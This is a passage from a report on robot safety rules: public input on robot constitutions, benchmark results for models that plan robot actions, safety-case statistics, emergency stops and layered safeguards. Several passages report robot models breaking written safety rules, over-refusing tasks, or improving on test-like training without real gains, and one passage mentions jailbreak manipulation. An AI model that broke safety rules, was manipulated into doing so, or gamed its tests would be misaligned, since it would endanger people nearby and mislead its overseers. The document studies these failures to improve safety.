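Companies wrote the robot constitutions described so far or had models generate them. Microsoft asked for public feedback on its draft (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Consultation helps, but the company still decides which comments to accept. Britain's safety principles for automated vehicles also need Parliament's approval, but manufacturers need no comparable approval for their constitutions.

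Sermanet and colleagues suggest that people could vote on which robot behaviors are desirable, and that developers could use the votes to choose a constitution. Rules with broad agreement everywhere could form a shared core, and each workplace or culture could adapt the rest. They say a survey of many regions and communities was beyond the scope of their work, and they expect each organization that deploys a constitution to hold its own vote and check the result. A hospital might manage this. A family could vote on rules such as whether the robot may enter a teenager's bedroom, but it could not test a constitution on hundreds of hazards.

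The best-known experiment with public input, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), concerned a chatbot. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on them. Roughly half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on the company's version and performed about as well on language and mathematics. Members of the public can therefore write rules that developers can use, at least for a chatbot. An online vote would be a poor way to consult care-home residents with dementia, who may depend on robots more than anyone.

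Votes also can't settle every kind of rule. The people who live with a robot should decide whether it may read the papers it tidies, because that is a matter of preference. But a majority could be wrong about whether bleach can be stored next to ammonia, so chemists and injury statistics are better guides for rules that depend on facts. Rules that protect visitors and neighbors need a third source of authority, such as a government, because the owner has no right to waive them. China's industry ministry, for example, is planning to require humanoids to get confirmation before intimate contact.

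Whoever approves a constitution would have to approve it for a particular model, because the model determines what the rules mean in practice. Sermanet and colleagues propose protecting an approved text with a digital fingerprint, which the robot would regularly compare with an official copy. This would detect any change to the wording, but not a software update that changed how the model interprets "with care", so the approver would also need to repeat the tests after every update.

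## How reliably robot models follow written rules

Suppose a family gives its robot the rule "Never carry anything hot past the baby." The robot first has to recognize that the rule covers a pan just off the stove. Then it has to make a plan that follows the rule, perhaps by going around the other side of the table. Finally, it has to carry out the plan without swinging the pan over the play mat on the way. A robot can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next, and most published tests measure only one.

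The 84.3% agreement score in the previous section measures only how well the model judged written instructions, since no robot had to act on its verdicts.

### Recognizing danger in text and video

Google DeepMind followed its first ASIMOV benchmark with a harder one, ASIMOV-2.0. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used it to test large and small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models date from September 2025, and all three companies have since released better ones.

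The text part again starts from US emergency-department reports. In one example, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her. The model answers four multiple-choice questions: which injury is most likely, how severe it would be, how the action would change the risk, and how severe the injury would be after the action. Five people labeled each scenario. The researchers dropped the scenarios that the labelers disagreed on, which left 319.

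GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the right type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. The top models were less accurate about actions, judging an action's effect correctly 74% of the time and the severity that remained after it 66% of the time. A robot needs to judge actions more than it needs to identify injuries, because recognizing a poisoning risk doesn't tell it whether alerting a grandmother is enough or someone must get the pill out immediately. These scores may overstate how well the models would do in real homes, which contain the ambiguous cases that the researchers removed.

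Smaller models mostly did worse. GPT-5-mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 on identifying the type of injury and 19% lower on recognizing severe risks. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller still, scored 17% lower on severity but only 5% lower on the type of injury, so size doesn't fully explain the differences. These results matter because robots need quick answers and may lose their internet connection, which favors small models that run on the robot.

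The video part used 287 AI-generated clips, each 5 to 10 seconds long. Of these, 94 showed a realistic injury, and the rest showed potentially confusing but harmless scenes. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy at recognizing risks was 27% lower on video than on text, and GPT-5's was 40% lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy dropped less.

One likely reason is that the writer of a scenario has already selected the relevant details. "He has a pill in his mouth" mentions the pill directly, while a model given a video has to pick it out from everything else in the room. The comparison isn't exact, because the clips did not match the written scenarios one for one, and some may have been harder. Google's models also generated the scenarios and clips, which may have helped Gemini.

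The models also had to identify the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from the human answers by less than 0.75 seconds on average and were within half a second of them in 56% of the clips. The human answers also varied, and the researchers kept clips in which their standard deviation was below one second.

An average error doesn't distinguish early answers from late ones. The difference matters because a robot that intervenes slightly late may not stop a child from swallowing a pill, whereas intervening slightly early is only annoying. Jindal and colleagues therefore compared early and late answers separately for two models and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to answer earlier than GPT-5.

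### Following rules about the robot's own body

The third part of ASIMOV-2.0 comes closest to testing conformance. The model is given a rule about the robot it is directing and a generated picture, and must point to the objects the robot may lift. One such rule limits each arm to 10 kg, requires two arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and forbids lifting anything heavier. Other rules concern temperature, sterility and gripper width. Jindal and colleagues based these categories partly on the industrial robot standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066.

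A response counts as a violation if any of its points in the picture falls on a forbidden object. Across the 164 pairs of rules and pictures, the models' violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. With so few pairs, the lowest rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

The models had the most trouble with rules about grippers. In one example, the robot had a simple clamp and could not lift anything whose off-center weight would make it rotate out of the grip, as a frying pan might when held by the end of its handle. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to grip the object.

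These rates don't predict how often a robot would break a rule in an ordinary kitchen, because the researchers designed the pictures to be difficult and every picture contained at least one forbidden object. The scoring can also favor unhelpful models, since a model that never pointed at anything would have a violation rate of zero.

A model can know a rule and still fail to apply it. In one test, the rule forbade the robot to touch anything hot from friction, and the picture showed a climbing rope that was glowing and smoking. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified the glowing section and added, "This is the part I must avoid touching." It then pointed at the rope because it had misread the request as asking for objects that broke the rule. Testing only whether the model recognized the hazard would not have revealed this error.

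Giving models more computation to reason before answering generally reduced violations, especially for the smaller models. So some of the smaller models' disadvantage comes from too little reasoning rather than missing knowledge. But the extra reasoning takes time, which reduces the speed advantage that was the reason for choosing a small model.

Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model to follow a fixed procedure: list every object in the picture, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and point only at the allowed ones. A further round of training penalized any point on a forbidden object. With only 200 training examples, this model had the lowest violation rate of the models compared, and its reasoning became 50% shorter. Its pointing accuracy did not change significantly, so it did not reduce violations by refusing to point. However, the training examples came from the same process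 as the test, so the result shows little about how the model would handle a different kind of rule.

### Planning by a rule

On July 30, 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2 ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning). This model plans a robot's steps and hands each one to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which controls the movement. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, compare it with earlier and rival models on two safety tests. One tests whether a model follows physical constraints while it reasons about a task, and the other whether it detects people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a review for the software company eesel, gives the scores:

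| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Rule-following seems to have improved a lot since 2025, although the test may differ from the one in ASIMOV-2.0. Google DeepMind's robotics model ER 1.6, released only in April, followed safety instructions about half as often as two general-purpose models. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model made for robots is better at robot safety. And if one update can raise a score by 50 points, a manufacturer needs to check that the next one doesn't lower it.

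Even 97.9% is far below the reliability engineers expect of a conventional safety function, such as the circuit that stops a robot when someone opens a gate. Jindal and colleagues hope that better models will eventually meet standards such as IEC 61508, which defines levels of reliability for such functions. For a function in frequent use, the lowest level allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average. A robot that applied one safety rule an hour and broke 2.1% of them would break a rule about every 48 hours. Many of those violations would be harmless, and a benchmark may contain harder cases than an average day at home, but to meet the standard, dangerous failures would have to be more than 2,000 times rarer than these violations.

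Google DeepMind also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for the planning model, which directs the robot by calling software tools, including the VLA. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it covers monitoring the robot's surroundings.

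A kitchen robot would need each of these abilities. If the owner asks for a 25 kg sack of rice and the robot can lift only 20 kg, the planning model should not call the lifting tool. If the sack is behind a locked door, the model should classify the task as impossible before the robot tries the door. If an unlabeled spray bottle is on the counter, the robot should ask what is in it.

Google DeepMind's launch post describes the benchmark but, as Utomo points out, gives no scores, leaving them to a separate safety technical report. A single score would not be enough to judge such a system, because a model could avoid every unsafe tool call by refusing all tool calls, or never act on a wrong guess by asking for help at every step.

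Eide and Holt, who proposed the scheme for authorizing individual robots described earlier, consider ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient. They argue that it measures a model's behavior under test conditions but does not address what a specific robot may do at a specific site. They have an interest in making this objection because they propose to fill that gap. The objection is still sound, because the same planning model could direct a small wheeled robot in an office and a heavy humanoid in a nursery.

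In the model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A manufacturer of care robots could therefore hardly base its safety argument on this model's scores.

### Stopping when a person comes near

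Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. Parada calls this kind of safe stop a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. Those standards also include timing requirements, which a detection score does not measure.

An earlier section calculated that a robot moving at 1 m/s needs to begin its response when a walking adult is at least 1.14 m away. That figure assumed a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. Utomo notes that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image per second. If a person appears just after one image, the model may have to wait almost a second for the next. With a reaction time of 1 second, and everything else unchanged, the minimum distance becomes

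1.6 × (1 + 0.3) + 1 × 1 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 3.48 m

even before counting the time the model needs to process the image. A walking adult covers 1.6 m between images, and so could be 2.5 m away in one and 0.9 m away in the next. A model that recognized everyone within 1 m would still be too slow to keep this robot from touching them.

The 93.0% detection score, like the agreement scores for constitutions, does not separate harmless errors, such as stopping for a coat on a hook, from dangerous ones, such as missing a child behind a laundry basket. Resuming work is also risky, because a room can look clear when a toddler is behind the sofa.

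A separate proximity sensor can stop the robot directly when someone approaches, so engineers don't have to rely on the model for this. The model could still decide things the sensor can't, such as whether the person wants to take the cup the robot is holding.

### Moving by a rule

Google DeepMind tested how well ER 2 directs tasks in three setups, which helps separate planning from movement. According to Utomo, ER 2 scored 74.0% when a human operator carried out its instructions by remote control, 60.0% when a VLA did so on a real robot, and 42.9% with a VLA in simulation. Utomo attributes the higher score with a human operator to people's ability to make up for unclear instructions and recover from a bad grasp. These scores measure task performance, not safety, but a human operator could also make up for a rule missing from the instructions. An operator told to "take the knife to the sink"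 will probably keep the blade away from people without being told to.

The VLA's success rate varies widely by movement. On the Apollo 2 humanoid, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 76.3% of attempts to pick something up from a shelf, but only 45.7% from the floor. With a different, five-fingered hand, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time and used a dustpan successfully 32% of the time. If house rules require the robot to sweep up a broken glass before anyone walks through, the planning model may understand the rule and choose the right tool, but the robot will still probably leave glass on the floor.

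The planner then has to detect that the sweeping failed. In one test, models processed a video of a task and placed each frame in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. ER 2 chose the right band 57.4% of the time, the best score of the models compared. Confusing neighboring bands may do no harm in the middle of a task, but a robot that wrongly classifies the sweeping as finished will tell the family that it is safe to come in.

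Many rules, such as "stop pouring when the cup is full", also depend on timing. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 found the right moment in a video 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a kettle pours 50 milliliters a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late would add 48 milliliters of boiling water to a full cup.

None of these figures measures whether a VLA obeys a rule given in words. The kitchen simulations by Huang and colleagues, described in the section on task specifications, tested this for one model. Adding safety rules to its prompt reduced violations only slightly. One possible reason is that such models learn movements largely from demonstrations. A recording of someone carrying a cup upright doesn't show whether the person did so because of a rule, a habit or the shape of the handle.

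On November 10, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new vision-language-action (VLA) model with better dexterity, reliability and safety. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the new system achieved a 96% success rate in a pick-and-pack pilot for Mercedes-Benz. This rate doesn't measure how well the system follows written rules, because a robot can pack a box successfully after swinging a part past a worker's head.

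### When circumstances change

How hard a rule is to follow can also change from moment to moment. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested four language-model setups that directed a humanoid working with a person. Each had five written safety rules based on thresholds. In 40 sessions across eight conditions, the minimum level of safety depended on the robot's model family.

The models had particular trouble with a graded speed rule, which lowers the speed limit as a person approaches. The robot has to work out the right limit each time, rather than choose between two options as it would under a rule such as "stop if anyone is within half a meter". Most models failed to work out the correct intermediate response, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash got it right consistently. The hospital speed limits in the section on site rules pose a partly similar problem, since the robot has to calculate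 when to start slowing down.

The researchers also varied how they managed the model's context, the text and other information it uses when it answers. A long session can produce more context than a developer wants the model to process, so some of it has to be removed. Changes in context management affected the models' diligence and judgment separately, so a robot might keep checking for people before every step and still choose the wrong speed when it finds one. A tester who only counted the checks would miss this error.

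The study averaged five sessions per condition, which is enough to reveal weaknesses but not to establish how often they would occur in use. The sessions followed a script, and none of the rules required judgments about meaning, as a ban on handing someone a tool blade-first would. Real users interrupt, change their minds and hand over tools, so following rules could well be harder in a household.

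The paper recommends leaving clear-cut limits and graded speed limits to ordinary software, which applies the same calculation every time. It also recommends a separate program to interrupt a model that keeps calling tools without making progress. This division is sensible, but it helps least with the blade, because ordinary software can't enforce that rule until something has identified the blade and determined which way it points. Deliberate manipulation can also make a model break rules that it follows reliably for ordinary users.

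### Does training on a written text carry over?

Training a robot's model on a constitution, instead of putting the text in its prompt, has the advantage that the model would not have to process a long text before each action. But training can't cover every household situation, so it has to affect the model's behavior in situations that were left out.

The best evidence on this concerns language models, not robots. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested its own conduct in fictional dilemmas. Its misbehavior on that test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well also helped.

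Training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The 200 training examples in ASIMOV-2.0 therefore call for caution, since they also resemble that benchmark's test. A robot model trained on them might become very good at pointing to objects it can lift without getting better at keeping bleach away from ammonia.

Anthropic has since given a less optimistic assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true because some training generalizes much better than other training, but developers can't yet rely on training to generalize.

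In a robot, what the model learns from a text would have to affect its movements as well as its answers. A model might learn from a constitution to respect people's privacy, explain the principle correctly when asked, and still direct the robot into an occupied bathroom to collect the towels. A manufacturer could test for this by excluding all examples involving bathrooms from the training data, then sending the robot to fetch towels while someone is in the shower.

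## Building a safety argument without a traffic code

Suppose an owner asks a home robot to carry a mug of hot tea from the kitchen to the living room, past a woman sitting on the sofa. The manufacturer's top claim might be that, in a home that meets its stated conditions, the robot can carry a hot drink past a person without an unreasonable risk of scalding anyone.

No public text has rules for carrying tea, so the manufacturer has to assemble its own. After consulting care workers, waiters and burn nurses, it might adopt four:

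- Do not spill the drink.
- Keep the mug at least 1 meter from people, except when handing it over.
- Hand it only to an adult who is looking at it, and otherwise put it down nearby.
- Never put it down within a child's reach.

The top claim then depends on five others:

| Supporting claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are adequate | Outside experts review them, and they cover nearly all of a fresh set of scald reports | The robot follows every rule and still scalds someone |
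| The engineers translated them correctly | People and the formulas reach the same verdicts on recorded deliveries | A formula passes a dangerous delivery because it measures the 1 meter from the robot's body, not from the mug |
| The robot recognizes when they apply | Tests in unfamiliar homes, with hot and cold mugs and people who are hard to see | The robot repeatedly misses one kind of person, such as a baby on the floor |
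| The robot obeys them | Measurements of distance, speed and spillage in physical trials with water | The robot detects a person and still brings the mug too close |
| It has a safe response when no rule fits | Trials that interrupt deliveries with different loads, floors and amounts of room | Ordinary use leads to a situation in which every available response would hurt someone |

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* recommends stating the assumptions behind each safety claim and choosing tests that can expose them. The claim about recognition, for example, assumes that the robot can tell a hot drink from a cold one. Tsai and colleagues point out that a hot glass may look almost identical to a cold one and suggest repeating the same handover with a cold, a warm and a dangerously hot glass. A robot that relies on ordinary cameras could easily fail this test, so the manufacturer might have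 it treat every drink as hot, which has little downside and removes the assumption.

Adequacy is the hardest claim to support, because nobody can count the hazards that nobody has thought of. The manufacturer could set aside 200 scald reports while it writes the rules, then check how many the rules would have covered. If they would have covered 190, the manufacturer has some basis for saying that the rules cover 95% of hazards. But the reports describe people carrying drinks, so they omit hazards specific to robots, such as losing power on the stairs, and the true figure is probably lower.

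### How many hazards the rules would catch

Assume that the rules cover 95% of hazards, that the robot recognizes 90% of the covered ones, and that it obeys the rule in 99% of the cases it recognizes. (These rates are illustrative.) The share of hazards that the rules handle is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.846

so about 15% are left to the fallback. Out of 1,000 hazards, 50 have no rule, the robot fails to recognize another 95, and it recognizes about 9 but breaks the rule anyway. That makes 154 in total.

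The calculation assumes perfect translation. If the engineers had mistranslated the rules for 2% of the covered hazards, and the robot mishandled all of those, the share handled would fall to 83%. Multiplying the rates is also valid only if testers measure each one on the cases that passed the previous step, so they can't simply multiply a recognition rate from a tidy laboratory by an obedience rate from cluttered homes.

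A manufacturer could truthfully advertise "99% rule compliance" for this robot, although that figure leaves out 145 of the 154 failures. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* warns about this kind of confusion and recommends that researchers distinguish success on hazards the robot has detected from success on all hazards. The difference also affects where engineers should spend their time, because perfect obedience would reduce the 154 failures only to 145, while raising recognition from 90% to 99% would reduce them to 69.

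To keep people safe in 999 of 1,000 hazards, the fallback would have to handle all but one of the 154, a success rate of over 99% and far higher than that of the rules it backs up.

In 145 of those cases, the robot may not detect that anything is wrong, so a fallback that depends on detection would often never start. The best protection is therefore one that is always in place. A lid on the mug and a low walking speed both reduce the harm whether or not the robot has seen the baby.

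### What a clean test record shows

If a robot breaks a rule with probability p in each delivery, and the deliveries are independent, the chance that it makes n deliveries without breaking a rule is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate of rule-breaking consistent with those n deliveries at 95% confidence. When p is small, this rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the robot breaks a rule in fewer than 1 in 1,000 deliveries, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 deliveries in which it breaks none.

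Small tests can rule out only much higher failure rates. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, calculates that failure rates of up to 13.9% remain plausible after 20 trials without a failure, and up to 5.8% after 50. A developer can run fewer trials by accepting less confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned control systems, calculates that about 45 clean runs are needed to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. It also finds that the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit being tested. For the tea robot, a single violation would raise the requirement from about 3,000 deliveries to about 4,700.

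At two minutes each, 3,000 deliveries take 100 hours, a reasonable laboratory project. But a robot that carries five drinks a day makes 1,825 deliveries a year, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 would allow almost two violations a year in every home. To show a rate of 1 in a million, the manufacturer would need 3 million deliveries, or more than 11 years of continuous work by one robot.

A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the testers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, makes this point about drugs that supposedly have no side effects. A tester who looks only for puddles would miss a mug that passed 20 centimeters from someone's face.

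The larger difficulty is that repeated trials may not be independent. *LEAF* (2026), which tests whether AI agents that control robots notice and fix their own failures, repeated tasks that an agent had failed, using a fresh agent each time. Pairs of runs had the same result in 54 of 60 cases with the model Opus 5.5 and in 52 of 72 with Sonnet 5.5. Some of this agreement could be chance, but it suggests that repeating a task often reproduces the same result instead of providing new evidence. *Physical AI* notes that trials that share a setup or an operator can also be related.

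Statisticians have an approximate correction for this. If testers make m deliveries in each home, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same home, then n deliveries are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 3,000 deliveries consist of 100 in each of 30 homes, and ρ is 0.5. They are then worth only 59 independent deliveries, and the plausible failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 5%. The manufacturer would learn more from 10 deliveries in each of 300 homes, though finding 300 willing families is harder than running a robot overnight.

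Even independent trials support a claim only about the conditions they sampled. A year after the tests, the family may have a crawling baby and a new glass table, and may be asking for soup instead of tea. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested a similar change on a warning system designed to miss 5% of failures, by varying how often runs began in one half of a room. When the system's data contained no runs from that half, it missed many more failures as such runs became common. When a quarter or half of the data came from there, the miss rate stayed near 5% even as the mixture changed. A manufacturer may therefore not need to know exactly how often families ask for soup, but it does need examples of every important way that carrying soup can go wrong, which is again the problem of adequacy.

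### Changes during a delivery

A robot can begin a delivery with the right safety rules and lose their protection on the way. Tsai and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The protection loses its *validity* when the robot's active constraints no longer express the right safety requirement for the current situation, such as when a dog walks in and the robot's rule covers only people. It loses its *viability* when the robot can no longer satisfy those constraints, such as when it detects the dog but is moving too fast to avoid both a collision and a spill.

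Their example of a desk lamp whose cord runs through the handle of a glass pitcher shows how the two are connected. Suppose the robot notices the cord and decides not to move the lamp yet. The owner then interrupts with another task. When the robot returns to the lamp, it may have lost its record of the cord, or it may rely on an approval given before someone moved the pitcher. If it pulls the lamp and then stops abruptly, its arm is safe but the cord stays tight, and the pitcher may still fall. To protect the pitcher, the robot has to keep the cord in memory, check it again before moving the lamp, and leave itself enough time to put the lamp down.

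Tsai and colleagues propose a test of the robot's understanding. Testers keep the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same, and change only whether the cord would pull the pitcher when the lamp moves. A robot that behaves identically in both cases has not taken the cord into account, even if the pitcher doesn't break. The manufacturer of the tea robot could likewise keep the route and the mug the same and change only whether the woman on the sofa is about to stand up.

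The paper proposes a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it does not show how often protections fail in these ways. It also assumes that the parts of the robot that carry out tasks cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot still has enough information, time and control to act safely. Both assumptions belong in any safety argument of this kind, but the second may be false for a robot with a full mug in a narrow hallway.

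### Why stopping is not always safe

If a robot is carrying tea, an emergency stop can spill it on the person the stop is meant to protect. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) tested emergency stops on a robot arm carrying water 60 millimeters deep in an open container at about half a meter per second. A stop that ignored the liquid took 0.72 seconds and tilted the water's surface by 26.4 degrees. A stop that accounted for sloshing took 0.99 seconds but kept the tilt to 5.0 degrees.

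In their model, the water rises at the wall of a round container by the radius times the tangent of the tilt. The container's radius was 40 millimeters, so the water would rise about 20 millimeters in the ordinary stop and 3.5 in the gentler one. A mug of that width, filled to 10 millimeters below the rim, would spill in the ordinary stop but not in the gentler one.

The gentler stop takes 0.27 seconds longer than the ordinary one. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.43 meters in that time, so the robot must begin to stop when the person is at least that much farther away. At another point in the arm's movement, the gentler stop was slightly faster, taking 0.68 seconds compared with 0.70 for the ordinary one.

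Hynninen and Kyrki used a fixed-base arm and a simple cylinder, and they acknowledge that real mugs are harder to model. Their method also treats every direction as equally hazardous. That assumption is wrong when a woman is sitting on one side of the robot, because the robot might swing a mug toward her while slowing down.

A more basic problem is that a humanoid walking on two legs falls over without power, whereas engineers usually design machines so that cutting the power makes them safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". In a conventional machine it uses for comparison, the switches that cut the power have a calculated rate of about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid depends on its balancing software to stand still, and nobody has an equivalent figure for that software.

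Ding and colleagues interrupted communication with a small humanoid robot in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but 12 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 22%, even if the trials were independent. The researchers, who work at Siemens, do not claim that the complete system meets a certified level of safety.

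Sometimes a humanoid should not try to stay standing. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) notes that forcing an upright stop during a fast run or a sharp turn can be worse than a controlled fall. Its system estimates whether the robot can still stop upright, then chooses between stopping and a controlled fall. In simulation, it stopped the robot successfully from 96.4% of about 180,000 starting states. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a monitor that triggers a stop while the robot can still stop safely. A robot carrying a mug of tea has no good way to fall, so it should walk slowly enough that it can always stop upright.

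Even if the robot stops perfectly, it is still holding the tea. Its fallback state should be roughly that the mug is upright on a stable surface, out of a child's reach, and the robot has let go and is standing still. This requires a suitable surface nearby, so before leaving the kitchen the robot should identify places to put the mug down, much as a driver on a mountain road keeps track of places to pull over.

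Some obligations last longer than the task that created them. If the owner cancels the tea while the robot is carrying it down the hall, the robot still has to put the mug somewhere safe before it starts anything else. It also has to turn off any kettle or tap it turned on, or make sure that someone else will. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that wipes up paint, is interrupted while rinsing the cloth, and later has to wipe a light-colored chair. Because a record that rinsing has begun does not show that the cloth is clean, they would keep the restriction on the cloth until the robot has checked it or an authorized person has lifted the restriction.

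They also want testers to count "safe noncompletion" as a separate result. A robot that gives up on the delivery and leaves the mug on a shelf fails at the task but protects the woman. If testers recorded only successful deliveries, this robot would score no better than one that dropped the mug in her lap.

### Whether rules belong in the model or outside it

The manufacturer can train the robot's model to follow the four rules, build separate safeguards that enforce them, or both. Kim and colleagues argue that robots in open-ended settings need separate safeguards at more than one level. In their design, a monitoring layer assesses risks. A "decision gate" can then reject a plan before the robot starts, and an "action gate" can change or block individual movements before the commands reach the motors.

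Kim and colleagues answer two opposing views. Some researchers want safety to come from the model itself, through training on human feedback or on written principles. Kim and colleagues accept that such training improves typical behavior, but object that if the model makes a mistake in an unfamiliar situation, nothing stops the robot from acting on it. Other researchers rely on one external safeguard, but each kind misses some hazards. A collision filter does not detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous, and a program that checks plans can't stop an arm that drifts off course.

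Separate safeguards can also interfere with each other. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks toward its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children might reject the plan, and the robot would freeze with the pan in its hand. In the paper's preferred design, the monitoring layer sets a zone around the child that the robot must not enter, extending 1 meter for a hot object rather than the 0.3 meters used for an ordinary collision risk. The action gate then slows the robot and sends it to a more distant counter.

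Sinha and colleagues put more emphasis on the model. They reject the idea that developers can first build a capable robot and then make it safe, and they describe safeguards during use as a final layer that complements safe design. They also raise two difficulties with separate safeguards. A safeguard for a general-purpose robot may need an equally broad understanding of safety, which makes it harder to verify. And when two parts represent the world differently or work at different speeds, the combination can do something unsafe that neither part would do alone. For example, a planner might approve a route based on where the woman was sitting two seconds ago, and the motion controller might then correctly follow that route into her path.

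Kim and colleagues concede that safeguards using large models may be slow and may share the main model's blind spots. Their claim that modular safeguards are "necessary" goes further than their argument supports. Their examples show that particular alternatives can fail, but do not rule out every other design.

Both sides want a well-trained model and additional safeguards, and they differ mainly over how much of a safety argument each part can support. Limits on speed, tilt and distance can stay in ordinary software, which engineers can test on its own and keep unchanged when they update the model. The model still has to judge whether the woman is asleep or reaching for her tea, and the manufacturer can get evidence that it does so reliably only by testing the whole system in realistic homes.

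Tsai and colleagues argue that developers need to work on safety separately rather than expect sufficiently capable robots to solve these problems, because a robot at the limit of its capability can fail at its task and still act safely. A robot that can't finish delivering a drink may still be able to put it down safely, and developers have to train and test that ability too.

### Narrowing the permitted tasks

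A manufacturer can also make the safety argument easier by limiting what the robot does. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, study a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. Because the task is narrow, they can state the main safety requirement in one sentence: the car must not collide with a pedestrian unless it is standing still. They trace possible accidents to conditions such as fog, lighting and speed, and give each condition a measurable range. While the car drives, software uses the current conditions to estimate how reliable the car's pedestrian detection is.

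A drink-carrying robot could have similar limits. The manufacturer might permit it to carry only mugs with lids, on one floor, along mapped routes with known places to put a mug down, and only when no children are present. Suppose, again for illustration, that these limits raise coverage to 99% and recognition to 98%, while obedience stays at 99%. The rules then handle 96% of hazards, and the fallback handles about 40 in 1,000 instead of 154. Engineers can also use the ISO 12100 method, which fails when the intended use is "household tasks", because they can list what might go wrong on three known routes.

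The drawback is that the robot will refuse many ordinary requests, including requests for soup, tea upstairs, and any hot drink while the grandchildren are visiting. Refusals also create risks that the manufacturer's argument may leave out. If an old woman with a tremor bought the robot because she spills her tea, she will carry the mug herself whenever it refuses. If she scalds herself, the injury would not count as a failure of the robot, although a less restricted robot might have prevented it.

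The robot must also recognize when it has left its permitted conditions. It may be easy to check whether a mug has a lid, but a child can come in through the back door halfway through a delivery. The robot can no longer refuse the task at that point, so it needs the fallback state described above.

A list of permissions can have more than two categories. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying which actions a robot may take by itself, which require confirmation and which it must never take. It also recommends that the software controlling the robot's tools and movements enforce these limits, so that they do not depend on the model's own explanation of what it is doing. The tea robot might carry lidded mugs freely, ask before carrying an open one, and never carry hot drinks on the stairs. The paper also recommends that testers report wrongful refusals of harmless tasks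 separately.

The manufacturer could then add tasks one at a time as it gathers evidence, as in the site-by-site authorizations described earlier. Each new task would need its own rules and tests.

### The candidates compared

The tea robot's four rules drew on several of the candidates. The table compares each candidate with traffic law on the five functions of a reference specification. The ratings are this report's own judgments, based on the evidence in earlier sections.

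| Candidate | Tells designers what to build | Gives testers a verdict | Tells other people what to expect | Helps settle responsibility | Comes from outside the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic law, for comparison | Yes, though vague duties need numbers | Mostly, once engineers formalize a rule | Yes, road users learn it | Yes, police and courts apply it | Yes, public authorities write it |
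| The careful human | Partly, it suggests behavior but few limits | Only with examples or trained examiners | Yes, visitors expect ordinary care | Yes, courts already use it | Yes, courts and professions develop it |
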